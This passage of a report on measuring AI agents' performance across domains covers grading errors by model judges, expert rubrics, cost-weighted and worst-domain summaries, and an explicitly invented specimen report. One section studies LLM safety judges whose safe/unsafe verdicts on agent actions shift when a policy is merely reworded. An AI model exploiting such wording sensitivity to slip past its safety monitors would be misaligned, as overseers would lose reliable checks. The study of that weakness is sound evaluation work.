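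### Model judges and incomplete reference answers

A typical model judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can accept "NYC" for "New York City" and reject an answer that uses the reference words in another sense. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the reference answer to a question about moving quickly on foot is "run", and a substring matcher would accept "a bank run".

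Feng and colleagues compared several graders on a sample of 998 answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them and judged 272 correct and 112 incorrect. They gave the other 16 no verdict because the answers were evasive or nobody could determine whether they were right. The model judges all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For graders that give partial credit, the table shows the average credit. The last column shows the result of applying the error model to an agent with a true score of 80%.

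| Grader | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Measured score for a true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 17.9 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Substring matching | 71.6 | 5.8 | 58.4 |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 80.2 | 2.7 | 64.7 |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 83.9 | 7.1 | 68.5 |
| FactForm | 91.8 | 7.3 | 74.9 |

The model judges did better than substring matching but still rejected many correct answers, partly because reference lists leave out acceptable answers or become outdated. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the original dataset were factually correct. In earlier development work on 26 such answers, judges that received only the reference answers gave an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also received relevant facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

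FactForm, the researchers' own grader, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone. The agent's answer plays no part, so a persuasive wrong answer can't steer the search.
2. The model condenses the results into a short factual note, or records that they don't settle the question.
3. A judge receives the question, reference answers, note and agent's answer, and fills in a fixed form.
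4. A program converts the form into a score.

If the answer matches a reference, the program gives full credit without using the note. Otherwise, credit normally depends on the note, and the judge uses its own knowledge only if the note is inconclusive. A false statement about what the question asks reduces the credit by three quarters, even when the answer matches a reference. The judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct makes up the last 10% of the score.

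FactForm's advantage comes entirely from accepting more correct answers. It gave wrong answers more credit than the simple right-or-wrong judge did, so it may be a poor choice where accepting wrong answers is more harmful than rejecting correct ones. The evidence also comes from questions that Wikipedia can often answer. Wikipedia would help much less with a dispute over a private contract, so using FactForm for both medicine and law could make the medical scores more accurate than the legal ones.

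You et al. describe judges that can gather more kinds of evidence by reopening files, querying a database, running the agent's code again or comparing a drug dose with current prescribing information. In principle, such a judge could check the final state and also assess the agent's written answer. You et al. compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured which responses people prefer, and You et al. call for tests of how reliably judges find and use evidence.

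### Judges that react to the wording of a rule

Model judges can also change their verdicts on the same agent behaviour when the grading instructions are reworded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. A language model reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each new version kept the same meaning. The researchers then measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when a judge received the same prompt again.

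Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning had the largest effect for most judges. It changed an extra 9.1% of verdicts by DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% by Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% by GPT-5.4-mini. Across these four judges, 18% to 43% of changed verdicts occurred when the policy's meaning stayed the same and the case was clear to human annotators. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy's content.

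GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when given the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent policies. Run-to-run variation seems a better explanation for these changes, since rewording added none overall.

The effect depended on the material. GPT-5.4-mini changed an extra 3.2% of verdicts on one collection of agent records and none on another. It was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the main policy but the most affected under a second one. Domains usually have their own grading instructions, so differences in wording could create differences between their scores. Test makers could check for this by rewording each domain's instructions and regrading the same answers.

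### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric splits the grading of a long answer into smaller questions. For APEX-Agents, the test of office work in banking, consulting and law, professionals wrote between one and ten criteria for each task. In the original version, Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion separately. Vidgen and colleagues compared its verdicts with experts' verdicts on 60 tasks, 20 from each profession. The model accepted 208 of the 212 criteria that the experts judged to be met (98.1%) and 7 of the 535 that they judged to be unmet (1.3%).

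These error rates are low, but an agent passes a task only if the judge accepts every criterion. If the errors are independent, the judge accepts a fully correct answer with probability 0.981^k, where k is the number of criteria in the task. Banking tasks have 2.9 criteria on average, legal tasks 4.6 and consulting tasks 4.7, so the judge would accept about 95%, 92% and 91% of fully correct answers, respectively. A true score of 80% would become roughly 76% in banking and 73% in consulting, even though the judge is equally accurate on each criterion in both domains.

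The real effect is probably smaller. When Vidgen and colleagues gave the judge the experts' own answers to all 480 tasks, it accepted every criterion. If its errors were independent, it would have rejected about 37 of them. The judge may make most of its mistakes on answers that use unexpected wording or only partly meet a criterion.

The rubric can also be wrong. Experts attempted 96 tasks from scratch that they hadn't worked on before, and the team found minor problems in the instructions, rubric or labels of about 10%. It then applied the corrections to the rest of the test. A judge may also favour its own answers. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the original leaderboard. It wrongly accepted only one of 84 criteria sampled for its own answers, but that sample is too small to rule out a modest preference.

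VADE uses a more elaborate procedure. One finance task states that a bank's allowance for credit losses, the money it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay, rose by 33% in six months. The agent has to decide whether the bank's loans have become riskier. Total loans grew by 39% over the same period, so the larger allowance alone doesn't show higher risk. The scoring rules list eight figures or conclusions that the answer must contain, seven errors that make it fail, and acceptable alternatives, such as amounts in millions instead of thousands.

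GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each judge an answer item by item. If they disagree, a third judge reads their findings and decides. In finance and law, an answer passes only if every item passes. Chen and colleagues checked 60 answers and found that the verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96.7% of the items.

Agreement on whole answers could be much lower. VADE's tasks average about 20 items, and if disagreements were independent, the judges and reviewers would agree on all 20 only about half the time. They would agree more often if disagreements were concentrated in a few answers. An agreement rate also doesn't give s or f, because it combines false rejections with false acceptances.

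Using two judges from different companies should reduce the influence of one model's habits, but one of the judges, Claude Opus 5, was also among the models tested and scored highest on the legal tasks. The reference analyses seem mostly sound. Finance specialists reviewed 186 tasks and found substantive problems in 12, nine of which concerned unfair scoring. A legal expert found a problem in one of 50 legal tasks.

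The grading procedure also differs between the two professions. In finance, each judge first reads the answer and checks the agent's search record without seeing the scoring rules, while in law the judge reads the files the agent produced. A fair comparison of an agent's finance and legal scores would therefore need separate estimates of s and f for each profession.

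## Which summary suits which decision?

The right summary depends on how well the user knows the task mix and on whether success in one domain can make up for failure in another.

| Situation | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| The user knows the mix, and gains in one field can offset losses in another | Average weighted by the task mix and the cost of errors |
| The user knows the mix only roughly | Lowest expected score among the plausible mixes |
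| The user has no idea of the mix | Worst-domain score |
| Gains in one field can't offset losses in another | A separate minimum for each domain |
| The user wants to know whether an average is enough | Between-domain variance, corrected for chance |

### When a weighted average is right

A company that pays to redo failed work can use a weighted average, because money saved on medical tasks can pay for redoing technical ones. It needs to know what share of its work falls in each domain, and it needs a score for every agent in each of those domains. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls a comparison unsupported if one agent has no results in a domain in the user's mix, since reweighting can't supply them.

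Huang also calculates how far the mix of work must change before the other agent becomes the better choice. For a company with 40% medical, 40% legal and 20% technical work, agent A gets 85% right and agent B gets 80%. A's lead shrinks fastest when technical work, where A is 25 points behind, replaces medical work, where it is 15 points ahead. Each percentage point of work that shifts this way reduces the lead by 0.4 points, so a shift of 12.5 points removes it. If the company can't rule out a shift of that size, it has only a weak case for A. On AGORA, the test of document work in eight domains, Gemini-3.1-Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 4.4 points when all domains count equally. Moving about nine percentage points of weight from business to finance would bring them level.

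A small lead may also be too uncertain to act on. Huang calls an agent the winner only if the 95% interval for its lead excludes zero and the lead is at least two points. Of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, the test of programming tasks, five had a clear winner, 39 were unresolved, and the result for one depended on how the tasks were weighted. When the intervals were made wide enough to cover all the pairs at once, no pair had a clear winner. When two agents are that close, price or speed is a better reason to choose between them.

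### When errors cost different amounts

A success rate treats a failure in one field as no worse than a failure in another. If an error in domain d costs c_d and the domain supplies a share w_d of the tasks, the expected cost per task is

w_1 c_1 (1 − p_1) + w_2 c_2 (1 − p_2) + … + w_D c_D (1 − p_D).

Suppose that a company has 300 tasks a month, 60% of them technical, and that errors have the costs in the table.

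| Field | Tasks | Cost of one error | Agent A: errors | Agent A: cost | Agent B: errors | Agent B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 60 | $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 | 12 | $12,000 |
| Law | 60 | $500 | 6 | $3,000 | 12 | $6,000 |
| Technical work | 180 | $50 | 81 | $4,050 | 36 | $1,800 |
| **Total** | 300 | | 90 | $10,050 | 60 | $19,800 |

Agent B has the higher success rate, 80% against 70%, but its errors cost almost twice as much, so the company should choose A. B becomes the better choice if a technical error costs more than about $267, for example because the agent maintains servers that the whole company depends on.

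This is still a weighted average, with weights proportional to w_d c_d. Medicine has 20% of the tasks but 61% of the weight, while technical work has 60% of the tasks but 9% of the weight. With these weights, A scores 89.8% and B scores 80%.

The calculation assumes that all errors in a field are equally serious. In their safety score, Rabanser and colleagues rate the severity of each violation of an agent's constraints as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from one. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations on 1%. A hospital might tolerate the first agent but not the second. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because averaging could hide rare catastrophic failures.

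### When the mix is unknown or losses can't be offset

For a user who knows nothing about the future mix of tasks, the worst-domain score is the agent's expected score in the least favourable case. Most users know more. Suppose a company expects technical work to make up between 10% and 40% of its tasks, with medicine and law sharing the rest equally. Agent A's success rate would be between 77.5% and 88.8%, while B's would be 80%. A company that wants the highest guaranteed rate should choose B. One that considers every share in the range equally likely can expect 83.1% from A, and should choose A if it can accept a rate as low as 77.5% in a bad year.

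An average can be the wrong summary even when the user knows exactly what mix of tasks the agent will face. If an agent gives a patient the wrong dose, its success at repairing printers doesn't help that patient. Each domain needs its own standard when failures in different domains harm different people, or when a single failure can't be undone.

### Can one domain veto a useful agent?

Ranking agents by their worst-domain scores can let an unimportant domain determine the order. Suppose a test adds crossword puzzles, and they become the worst domain for both agents, with agent A solving 20% and agent B 15%. A now ranks higher, even though hospitals and law firms don't need an agent to solve crosswords.

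A very hard domain can do the same. In NatureBench, the test of scientific research, the best agent matched only 35.7% of the biomedical papers. A laboratory that required 50% in every domain would reject every agent, even for work in protein biology, where Claude Opus 4.7 matched 56.2%.

The objection is sound against a single worst-domain score, but it has much less force against separate minimums based on the harm that failures cause. Suppose that using an agent instead of a person saves v_d per task, and that the person makes no errors. The agent is worth using in domain d if its errors cost no more on average than it saves, so that c_d (1 − p_d) ≤ v_d. The minimum score is therefore

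m_d = 1 − v_d / c_d.

With the error costs above, and savings of $60 per medical or legal task and $20 per technical task, the minimums are 94% in medicine, 88% in law and 60% in technical work. Agent A passes in medicine and law, and B passes only in technical work. The company can still use an agent in the fields where it passes, and leave the remaining tasks to people or another agent. Crosswords would have no minimum, because a wrong answer does no harm.

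Some harms are hard to price, and other industries limit the failure rate directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial safety standard whose highest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Agent benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate such rates. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 flawless tasks, and a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

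Minimums have drawbacks too. Somebody has to judge how harmful each kind of failure is, which a worst-domain score doesn't require. A company should also fix its minimums before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose ones that its favourite agent passes. And an agent can pass by luck. If agent A's 95% in medicine comes from 100 tasks, its interval runs from 89% to 98%, which is too wide to show that it meets a minimum of 94%. Where errors do serious harm, the lower end of the interval should meet the minimum. If several agents pass, the company can choose between them by weighted average, because a minimum gives no credit for a score above it.

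### Does an overall ranking predict the ranking in one field?

A user can check the corrected variance to decide whether the average is enough or the domain scores are needed. It is a poor basis for choosing which agent to buy, because an agent can lower its variance by getting worse at what it does best.

A buyer who has one agent's domain scores still needs to know whether a rival is better in the field that matters. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared overall rankings with rankings in narrower parts of finance. They used language models to generate 685 multiple-choice questions from a corporate finance textbook and 199 from a book on personal finance, treating each chapter as one competency. They then compared the tested models' ranking by accuracy on each competency with their ranking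 by average accuracy. The table gives the mean rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Six commercial models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Personal finance | 0.80 | 0.64 |

If six models swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth, the correlation is 0.83. A buyer who relied on the overall ranking would get the second-best model for that competency.

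Chance probably explains part of the disagreement. The study's three benchmarks average about 22 questions per chapter, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 11 points, which is enough to reorder models of similar ability. But the commercial group mixes flagships such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with much smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini, and it is easy to predict which of these will rank higher. A buyer choosing between flagships might therefore find the overall ranking less helpful than 0.84 suggests. The study also used multiple-choice questions rather than multi-step work, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

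Changing the weights of an average may matter less than looking at each domain separately. *LivingArena* (2026), a tournament in which language models test one another's knowledge, compared a version where subjects were freely chosen to a set of six single-subject tournaments, weighted equally. The two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.976, and no model moved by more than one place, but the rankings within individual subjects differed substantially. In *CoEval* (2026), a small study that generates tests for specialised fields, three different models came first across four domains.

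### Sending each task to the best agent

Domain scores, unlike a single number, let a user send each task to the agent that does best in its field. A company with equal amounts of medical, legal and technical work could use agent A for the medical and legal tasks and agent B for the technical ones. It would get 88.3% of tasks right instead of 80%, and its lowest domain score would be 80%. The company would first have to recognise which field each task belongs to. If it sent one task in ten to the wrong agent, its success rate would fall to 86.7%. For tasks that span several fields, the choice of agent would not be obvious.

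On AGORA, this approach would raise the overall score from 59.4% to 64.1%. Gemini-3.1-Pro would keep its five best domains, GLM-5.1 would handle finance, and GPT-5.5 would handle law and technology. The lowest domain score, still in finance, would rise from 41.0% to 56.4%.

Choosing the best agent for each domain and scoring it on the same questions overstates the gain, because an agent that comes first in a domain probably had some good luck there, which won't carry over to new tasks. Suppose five agents all had true scores of 50% in every domain and their results were independent. On a test with AGORA's domain sizes, choosing the highest scorer in each domain would appear to beat the best single agent by about 5.5 points, although it would bring no gain on new tasks. The apparent gain on AGORA is 4.7 points. The models there do differ in ability, so some of that gain may be real, but its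 size alone is no evidence of that.

The whole gain comes from the 129 questions in finance, law and technology, of which the chosen agents answered 78 correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 61. In finance, GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.5 by one question.

An evaluator can get a fair estimate by choosing the agents on half of each domain's questions, scoring them on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Scoring them on new questions is better still. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports on a 149-team competition with a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for 20 entries in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 entries in the execution track. With only 13 entries, a rough 95% interval for the execution track's correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have had some predictive value there, but nobody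 could have relied on it.

Choosing an agent for each question instead of each domain could in principle get more answers right. Guo and colleagues found 56 AGORA questions that none of the eight models solved, so a perfect choice every time would give 306 correct answers, or 84.5%. But the user would have to know in advance which model would be right.

### A specimen report

All the numbers in this example are invented. One agent attempted each task once in a single harness, and every task came from a different source. To check the grader, experts first identified 80 right and 40 wrong answers in each domain from the agent's work on separate practice tasks. The brackets show a 95% interval for each domain separately.

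| Domain | Tasks | Measured score (%) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score corrected for grading errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 200 | 88 (83–92) | 77 of 80 | 2 of 40 | 91 (84–97) |
| Law | 100 | 68 (58–76) | 64 of 80 | 2 of 40 | 84 (68–100) |
| Technical work | 300 | 85 (81–89) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 40 | 87 (82–92) |

| Summary | From measured scores | After correcting for grading errors |
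|---|---|---|
| Task-weighted average | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| Domain-weighted average | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| Lowest domain score | 68% (law) | 84% (law) |
| Standard deviation between domains | 10.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard deviation after subtracting chance | 10.3 points | 0 |

Grading errors may explain why the agent's measured scores make it look seriously weak in law. The grader rejected one in five right answers in law, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the other two fields. Chance explains very little of the spread in the measured scores, but after correction for grading errors, the three scores differ by less than we would expect from chance alone. The agent could still be weak in law, because the corrected score could be as low as 68%.

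A technical-support company that requires a success rate of at least 80% can use the agent, since the lower end of the corrected interval is 82%. A law firm with the same minimum can't yet decide. It could ask lawyers to grade all 100 legal answers, which would remove the grader's errors. If they judged 84 answers right, the interval would narrow to 76–90%, which still includes scores below the minimum. At an 84% success rate, the firm would need about 400 legal tasks to show that the agent meets its standard.
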